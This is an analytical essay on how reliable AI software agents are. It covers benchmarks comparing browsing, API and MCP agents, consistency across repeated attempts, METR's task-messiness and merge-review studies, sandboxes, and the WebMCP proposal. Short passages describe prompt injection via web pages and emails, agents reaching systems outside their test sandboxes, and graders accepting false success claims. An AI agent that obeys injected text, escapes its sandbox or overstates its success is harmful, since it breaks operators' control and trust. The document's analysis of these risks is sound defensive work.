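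In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared agents that browse web pages with agents that call APIs. They used WebArena, a set of copied websites that includes a shop, a map, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. One task asked how many changes a certain user had made to a project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled past other people's entries until it ran out of its 15 steps, then answered that the user had made none. The API agent got the list and counted the user's entries with three lines of code.

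Across the whole benchmark, the browsing agent completed 14.8% of tasks, the API agent 29.2%, and a hybrid agent that could browse or call APIs 38.9%. The API agent did better on sites with good APIs. GitLab had 988 documented operations, while the forum had 31, with no documentation and no way to search posts. Song and colleagues had a model write the missing documentation and created some new operations themselves. Some of the API agent's success therefore came from this preparation, which is comparable to building a fixture for a robot.

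### When the API lacks a function

Models have become much better at using screens since then, and in some recent experiments agents that use the screen do better. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as renaming audio tracks and editing slides. Some agents worked only with the screen, mouse and keyboard. Others used text commands, taken from an existing project, that were written for each application, and could not edit the files directly. Both kinds of agent got the same goal, starting files and final checks.

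With GPT-5.4, the screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the command agent 24.3%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 55.9% and 24.3%. The main reason for the gap is probably that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks in the tasks, though differences in the programs that ran the models may also have contributed. The best command agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, reached 48.2%. After the researchers repaired the missing and faulty commands, success rose to 69.3%, above any screen agent. They treat this as an upper limit because they used information from the final checks to decide what to repair. A developer who doesn't know the tasks in advance would miss some of the needed commands.

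Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failed runs from the best agent using commands and 80 from the best agent using the screen. With commands, 75 failures came from operations that were missing or did not work as documented. With the screen, 31 came from failing to find the right control and 49 from doing steps in the wrong order, leaving some out or stopping early. Some command agents also gave new objects the wrong names, because the application's screen normally supplies a default name and the commands did not.

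The advantage depended on the application. In a game-design program, the best command agent completed every task, while the best screen agent completed 84%. In the Chrome browser, the best command agent completed only 35% of tasks, while the best screen agent completed 88%.

Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow found a similar problem with tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model a list of commands it may call. They tested each model on 729 office tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and the business system ERPNext, with three ways to do them. One was a terminal agent, which could write its own code and call any part of each platform's API.

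| Model | MCP tools | Web browser | Terminal with API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

Agents with more tools did not succeed more often. On ServiceNow, agents with 83 narrow MCP tools completed under 19% of the tasks. MCP agents did best on ERPNext, where they had only seven tools, because those tools could create, read, change or delete any kind of record. An MCP agent given the iPad task found the right item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. Replacing the narrow tools with one that could call any part of the API closed nearly the whole gap.

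Three of the four models succeeded about as often in the browser as in the terminal, but the browser cost more. With Claude Opus 4.6, a task cost $1.22 on average in the terminal and $3.97 in the browser, because in the browser the model had to read long descriptions of each page.

The browser also worked in some cases where the API misled the agent. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this feature depends on cookies stored in the browser. When the terminal agent called what looked like the right address, nothing changed. The server still returned code 200, which normally means success, instead of an error message that could have helped the agent. The terminal agent failed every task of this type, while the web agent could switch users in two clicks.

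With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right agent for each task would raise the success rate to 89.1%. Some of this apparent gain is probably luck, since one agent run twice would also solve slightly different sets of tasks. When Sonnet had both interfaces, its success rate was only 72.1%. Opus with both interfaces reached 83.0%, the best result on ServiceNow.

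In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four tasks, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. Each program offered the same functions as buttons on a screen and as text commands. With the same Gemini Flash model, the two interfaces scored within four points of each other, and the screen did better on two tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck built the screens for agents, so the gap might be larger in an ordinary program with crowded menus. Still, together with the other two experiments, this suggests that the available functions now matter more than whether the agent clicks or types commands.

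Offering both interfaces usually helps a little. According to *WeaveBench* (2026), having both raised success on the *MCPWorld* tasks by 4.5 points over the better single interface, and by 3.2 points on OSWorld-MCP, another set of desktop tasks. On WeaveBench's own tasks, which combine screen work with work in files and code, agents with one interface completed at most 3.5%, and agents with both did about ten times better. An agent may also ignore the tools it has. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a finding that even strong models used the available tools on only 36.3% of the OSWorld-MCP tasks.

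An API may lack some functions by design. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out that an API key with broad permissions can let an agent bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that protect an account on the web page. A company may therefore prefer an API that lets agents read orders but not cancel them, even if the agents complete fewer tasks.

### From copied websites to live ones

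The WebArena sites are copies, so every agent meets the same pages, whereas live sites change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 web tasks from a collection published in 2023 and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. The researchers then assembled 300 working tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 agent completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed about 30% each.

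Developers had reported rates near 90% for some agents on an older test, WebVoyager. Differences in test design may partly explain the drop from those rates. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample of the new tasks. WebVoyager's automatic grader also accepted some false claims of success. The drop does not show the effect of moving from copies to live sites, because WebVoyager used live sites too.

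Wrong or missing filters and sorting (for example, overlooking a price limit) caused 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation caused 19.6%. Most of the errors therefore had little to do with finding buttons. An API could make a price limit easier to set, but the agent would still have to notice that the user asked for one.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested three models on tedious tasks in copied websites and then on 70 similar tasks on live ones. GPT-5's success rate fell from 48.3% to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.8% to 24.3%, a drop of about a third for each. GPT-4o's rose from 3.4% to 5.7%, but 5.7% is only four tasks. The live tasks differed from the copied ones and may have been harder. Answers were also hard to check because the live sites kept changing, and many sites blocked the agents.

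Later results on the live tasks from *An Illusion of Progress?* are hard to compare with the original results. In October 2025, the best of 22 agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier 61.3%. That agent ran GPT-5 inside a general-purpose browsing program, so its lower score probably reflects the program more than any decline in the models.

Some researchers still use copies of websites but add back the problems found on live ones. *WebForge* (2026) inserts pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections into its artificial sites. *WAREX* (2025) added realistic faults to three existing tests and found that agents that had done well under normal conditions did much worse. This resembles the experiments that moved a robot's camera and changed nothing else in the scene. Adding faults deliberately makes the cause of a failure easier to identify than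 testing on a live site does, but only for faults the researchers thought of.

Researchers can vary layouts in the same way. *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same websites, and *A Decade in a Day* (2026) repeats tasks across different releases of six desktop applications. An agent that succeeds only with the layout it knows resembles the robot policies that reached for the bottle's old position.

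### Half-finished work on long tasks

Most of the tasks so far take a person a few minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on complete pieces of professional work that involve several applications. There are 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). They run on a virtual computer with imitation websites, so the environment is still controlled.

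*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores. The full score counts a task only if everything is right at the end, while the partial score gives credit for each part that passes its checks. In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported these results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen team:

| Model | Fully completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

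The larger model's partial score includes full credit for the 21.2% of tasks it finished. On the others, it averaged about 41% of the credit. A half-finished set of slides may still save someone an hour, but sorting out a half-finished payroll run could take longer than doing it all by hand. Other companies' models may do better.

Qwen-CUA-Max took about 207 steps per task and succeeded on 21.2% of tasks. If mistakes were equally likely at every step and could never be undone, that success rate would mean that 99.25% of steps went right. Most tasks would fail even at that rate, so agents doing long tasks need either extremely reliable steps or a way to notice and undo mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure analysed in *OSWorld 2.0*, including losing track of requirements or of information found earlier, missing changes that the screen does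 not show, and inadequate checking. Clearer buttons would not help much with most of these.

### Repeating the same task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured whether customer-service agents always fail the same tasks or fail each task now and then, which an average success rate cannot show. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses typed API commands to look up or change records. A program then compares the final database with the correct result. The retail part has 115 tasks and 15 commands, according to *CAST* (2026).

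The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ attempts. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the published figure is the average over all tasks. With eight successes in ten attempts, for example, the estimated chance of four successes in a row is $70/210$, or one in three.

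Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. If each task is attempted eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks and the second on 1.7%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the others to people, but it would need to supervise the second agent on every task.

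GPT-4o completed under half of the *τ-bench* tasks, and its rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at a retail task was below 25%, so a short list of typed commands and a tidy database did not make it consistent. Newer models may do better, but *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found a year later that leading models still completed fewer tasks reliably as the number of attempts grew. *τ-bench* has no version with a screen, so it can't show whether the same models would have been less consistent on a website.

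Its successors vary the customer's behavior more. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the customer can also change settings, as in a technical support call, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent therefore shares control of the system with someone who may make mistakes. Another version, τ-trait, gives customers different personalities. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides the rate of three successes in a row by the average success rate, which separates consistency from ability. The two hypothetical agents above would score 1 and 0.36.

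### What still varies when the interface is fixed

People phrase the same request differently and leave out details. An API can require a date, but it can't determine which Tuesday the user meant. In *τ-bench*, a model plays the customer, so the conversation also changes between attempts, and some of the measured inconsistency comes from the customer rather than the agent.

The records behind an API also vary, even if its commands never change. Two customers may have the same name, or an order may be missing its address. Bechard and colleagues found that setting "so_required" to 1 in ERPNext allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. The command is valid and the server accepts it, so the agent gets no warning.

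The model's output can change even when everything else stays the same. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade agents, with a setting that should make it choose the most likely word each time. Over three runs on the same material, the success rates it assigned still had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on average. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) separates this kind of variation from the effect of prompt wording by first measuring how much scores vary when exactly the same test is repeated, then rewording the prompt.

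Small tests add uncertainty. On the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, a success rate of 50% in a single run has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so two agents that score 50% and 58% may be equally good.

Because resets are cheap, developers can reduce this uncertainty by running many trials, which robot makers can rarely afford to do. Developers still have to pay for the model. As with the robot earlier, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At the average costs that Bechard and colleagues report, that many trials would cost about $270 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a terminal and about $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 in a browser. A company could easily justify the smaller sum for one routine task, such as resetting passwords. The result would apply only to the requests and records in the trials, and the company would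 have to repeat the trials whenever it changed the model.

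## AI agents in everyday digital work

In most experiments on software agents, the agent gets a clear request and a program checks the result. Office work often has vaguer requests and no automatic check. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has studied this difference by rating its own test tasks for "messiness" and by comparing code that passes automatic tests with code that a software project would accept.

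### Sixteen kinds of mess

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on 170 software and research tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. They summarize each agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

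They also rated the tasks from their two longer sets, which take people at least a minute, for 16 features they expected to be common in real work and hard for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number of features present. The table lists six of the features with invented office examples.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
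| The surroundings change even if the agent does nothing | Colleagues keep editing a shared budget |
| An early mistake can do permanent harm | An email goes to the wrong client |
| The agent has to find out something it could not know in advance | Only one manager can approve travel |
| The task provides no way to check the answer | Nobody has an answer key for a market report |
| Meeting the stated criteria may miss the purpose | A summary fits the word limit but omits the decision |
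| It is hard to tell what caused a change | Sales rise after the agent edits a page in a holiday week |

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks also tended to take people longer, so the researchers compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success relative to that prediction by roughly 8.1%. The researchers define the gap between actual and predicted success as a difference in one place and as a ratio in another, so for a task with a predicted success rate of 60%, an extra point lowers success by either eight percentage points or about five. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in this gap.

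These results do not allow a prediction for the research paper. A straight line would subtract about 70 percentage points at a score of 12, which would leave most agents below zero.

Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group, so the gap between the groups did not close.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* focuses on how well models perform rather than how fast they are improving. No model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and the article argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closer to real work. The 30% figure reflects the tasks' length as well as their messiness, and the models are now old. But the complaint about realism is fair, and METR largely agrees. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of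 Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work.

The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of mess, because the researchers chose features that they already thought would trouble current models. In one experiment, a feature that made it harder for people to find a fact in a folder of reports did not make it harder for an agent. The researchers gave the folders random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and stopped specifying in the question which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

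The original question mentioned "the AR report", but the file name used "ARA". The agent often searched for the exact term, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. The improvement might be luck, since there were only about a hundred runs. Still, the long human times show that untidy files can slow people down without hindering an agent.

### From half the time to 99% of the time

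A time horizon at 50% reliability gives little information about rare failures. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% reliability, which were four to six times shorter, but they did not think they had enough data to measure horizons at 95%.

Their formula gives a rough idea of what higher reliability would require. If $h$ is an agent's time horizon, $t$ is the length of a task, and $p$ is the chance of success, the formula is equivalent to

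$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly the agent gets worse as tasks get longer. If success reaches 80% on tasks five times shorter than the horizon, then $5^\beta = 4$ and $\beta$ is about 0.86. A success rate of 99% then requires tasks about 200 times shorter than the horizon. An agent with a 110-minute horizon would reach it only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

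This extrapolates well beyond the data, and the formula is only approximate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same problem may affect the messiness result, which depends on how well task length predicts success.

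### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Software developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before merging it into the shared code. Automated tests can check whether the new code gives the right outputs. Maintainers also want readable code, documentation, and new tests that catch later mistakes.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often an agent's code passed tests with how often it was ready to merge, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. All four that had passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests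 had missed.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a pull request that had passed, and an average of 42 minutes per pull request across all 15. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task. On these rough figures, starting from the agent's work would save an average of 36 minutes, minus the time spent instructing the agent and reviewing its work. Instructing and reviewing can take a long time. In a separate METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools.

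A follow-up by METR (2026) used better judges, four maintainers from three well-known projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code with automatic tests.

Maintainers can disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Many rejections were for style, but some changes broke other code or did not solve the original problem.

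The benchmark scores also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. This evidence is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

The agents in this study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models cannot meet the maintainers' standard.

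These reviews are closer to everyday work than a benchmark is, but they do not give a failure rate for agents in commercial use. To measure that rate, an operator would have to count both tasks and failures, as Waymo counts miles and crashes. It would also have to keep checking work that seemed finished, because a customer may discover a wrong invoice months later.

### Where digital variety comes from

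Websites change without warning. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* mentions that new button labels, unexpected pop-ups and unusual date pickers can cause problems for an agent. A website's owner may also change every page on the same day.

Many business rules are unwritten. For instance, an accounts clerk may know not to pay the invoice a supplier sends on Monday, because the supplier always sends a corrected one on Thursday. An agent that follows every written rule could still pay both.

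Kwa and colleagues found a sign of such knowledge in work on METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make the same changes. A job that takes a maintainer ten minutes could take a skilled newcomer between 50 minutes and three hours. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would.

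Agents can make this worse by not looking for information. In one of METR's tasks, agents knew that a file on the same computer described an unfamiliar API, but they typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error. Guessing works tolerably well with an API that reports errors, but a payment to the right supplier for the wrong invoice may not produce one.

Logins and permissions add more variation. Two employees who open the same page may see different buttons, and an agent may lose access halfway through a task when its session expires. Its operator could avoid many such interruptions by giving it an administrator's account, but then a mistake could affect every record in the company.

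Other people also edit the same files. Suppose colleagues change a shared spreadsheet six times an hour at random moments. If an agent reads the sheet, works for ten minutes and then writes its result, there is a 63% chance that someone has changed the sheet in between. If the agent needs only ten seconds, the chance is under 2%. Most of these edits will be harmless, but someone may have inserted a row, so that the agent writes its March figure in the row for February. A server can prevent this by rejecting the agent's change if the sheet has changed since the agent read it.

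In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the web pages, emails or documents that an agent has to read for its work, hoping the agent will follow them. An attacker who finds a situation in which the agent fails can recreate it as often as he likes. A long record of success with ordinary pages is therefore little reassurance, because the attacker may choose a page unlike any of them.

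### Sandboxes and geofences

To set up a sandbox, an operator typically gives the agent a separate virtual computer with copies of the files it needs, and lists the network addresses that programs on that computer may contact. Software outside the agent enforces these limits. If the agent deletes a folder by mistake, it deletes only the copy, and the operator can restore the starting state in seconds.

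This protection depends on correct configuration. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached systems outside their test environments.

Geofences and sandboxes limit where a system can act, but they do not make the task inside simple. A robotaxi can meet a flooded street inside its service area, and an agent in a sealed sandbox can misread a contract. A sandbox's boundary may also be harder to inspect than a geofence's, because it consists of many settings, stored passwords and connections rather than a line on a map. An agent trying different ways to finish a task may use one of these that the operator had forgotten.

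Everyday work also requires agents to act outside the sandbox. An agent that answers customers has to send real emails, and the operator cannot undo an email once the customer has read it. A sandbox is therefore much more useful for tests and drafts than for the final step. One way to protect that step is to require a person's approval. With a pull request, for example, an agent's code changes do not affect the shared program until a maintainer merges them, but the maintainer has to spend time on every request, including the good ones.

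### Websites that publish commands

Several companies are trying to add structure to ordinary websites. The best-known proposal is WebMCP, from teams at Google and Microsoft, which lets a page offer commands to an AI agent in the user's browser.

Suppose someone wants a restaurant table for four on Friday. An agent would normally have to find the booking form, figure out the calendar and choose from a menu of times. With WebMCP, the page registers a command, such as "book_table", with a description and a list of the values it needs. The agent reads this list and sends the date, time and number of guests, and the browser runs the restaurant's own booking code on the page. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, notes that the user stays logged in and can watch what happens.

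A large part of the appeal is that people are already signed in to the sites they use. According to notes from a W3C Community Group, part of the organization that develops web standards, the developer of an early version realized this. The browser could use those sessions, so the agent did not need a new way to prove who it was acting for.

Chrome's (2026) guide to the proposal gives the example of one site's form asking for a full name and another's asking for separate first and last names. A declared command specifies which format the site requires, much as a fixture leaves only one way to insert a part. Chrome says that this can significantly improve reliability but gives no figures. It also warns that complex sites may need substantial changes and that an agent has to visit a page to detect whether it has any commands.

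WebMCP spread quickly in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Shopify put ten commands on every online shop that uses Liquid, its standard page template system. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released a preview that can add commands without changing a site's own code. OpenAI then let ChatGPT's desktop browser use such commands. If a page has no suitable command, ChatGPT can go back to clicking and typing to continue the task.

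WebMCP was still an unfinished proposal in autumn 2026. Nabors (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that the draft is not on W3C's formal path to becoming a standard. Chrome offers it through version 156 in an origin trial, which lets websites try an experimental browser feature for a limited time. Microsoft's trial in the Edge browser was due to expire on 17 November 2026, according to its *WebMCP* sign-up page. Nabors also reports that the developers removed two functions in March, replaced another weeks later and then moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser. Early adopters therefore had to update the commands that were supposed to protect agents from changes to web pages.

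If Shopify published a misleading description of a shared command, agents could make the same mistake in many shops at once, whereas a confusing button in one shop affects only that shop. But Shopify could also correct the description for every shop at once.

### Narrow permissions

Some of the new commands deliberately stop before the final step. Shopify's checkout command takes the shopper to the payment page with a full cart but does not complete the purchase. This doesn't prevent an agent from picking the wrong shoes, but it gives the shopper a chance to notice before paying.

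Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* describes similar limits in ChatGPT. The browser shows whether a command only reads data or can also change it. ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a site, and again before actions such as purchases, deletions and messages. OpenAI still warns about prompt injection, because a malicious site can write a deceptive description for a command or return harmful text as its result.

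Confirmation requests become less useful as they become more common. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and 49 of the proposed actions are fine, its user may soon approve every request without reading it. It is probably better to ask only about actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to undo, and to make the other actions reversible.

### An ODD for an AI agent

Before most of these products existed, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed a broader kind of limit. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certify a generic vehicle. She therefore wants developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) for each intended use of an AI system.

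Her proposal has five basic categories, which cover the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. A team works through the categories for one application, lists the hazards, and rates each by severity and likelihood. A model that drafts advertisements and summarizes medical records would need two assessments, even if the software were identical.

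This helps an assessor to find hazards, but Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate their likelihood. Most of her categories also differ from the limits in a robotaxi's ODD, which the car can check as it drives. An agent would need limits of that kind too. An invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop might have these:

| Attribute | Limit | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refunds only | The agent's key permits no other change |
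| Amount | At most $100 | The payment system rejects larger sums |
| Record | Exactly one order matches | A database search |
| Interface | The API version used in the trials | The version number in each reply |
| Request | No sign of fraud or a legal dispute | The model's reading of the message |

Ordinary software can enforce the first four limits however badly the model behaves, but the last one depends on the same model that might misunderstand the request. Waymo's cars had the same difficulty with roadworks.

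When a request falls outside the ODD, the agent can pass it to a person. This is usually easier than stopping a car, because the agent has no traffic behind it. The operator still has to plan for staffing and for unfinished work, such as a refund that has gone out while the order remains open. If the API changes overnight, every request will be outside the ODD the next morning, and a team that normally handles 20 difficult cases a day may receive 2,000.

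### Cheaper than rebuilding streets

All this work suggests that ordinary websites do not give agents the structure that a fixture gives a robot. If they did, companies would have little reason to publish a second set of commands for the same forms. But companies also have commercial reasons to publish them. Shops want sales from people who use agents, and commands can make an agent faster and cheaper to run even if it would have succeeded by clicking. The spread of WebMCP is therefore evidence of demand, but only weak evidence of how often agents fail without it.

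Software agents arguably still have an advantage, because the missing structure is cheap to add. A city that wanted to separate robotaxis from other traffic would have to rebuild its streets one at a time, while a software company can write a command once and copy it. If ten commands cost a platform $50,000 to develop and a million shops use them, the cost is five cents per shop. A software update is also less disruptive than roadworks, and mistakes in it are easier to reverse.

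This reply is convincing for things that many sites have in common, such as carts, calendars and address forms, but weaker for the rules of a particular company. If a firm has 200 internal procedures, and each takes a day of interviewing staff, writing and testing, the work might cost $100,000 at $500 a day. The firm would have to repeat some of it whenever a supplier, a law or a manager changed. The work may still be a good investment, but no other firm can use the result, so the cost cannot be shared among firms.

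Once a company has written down a procedure completely, a conventional script may carry it out for much less money. That leaves the agent with the requests for which the company has added the least structure.
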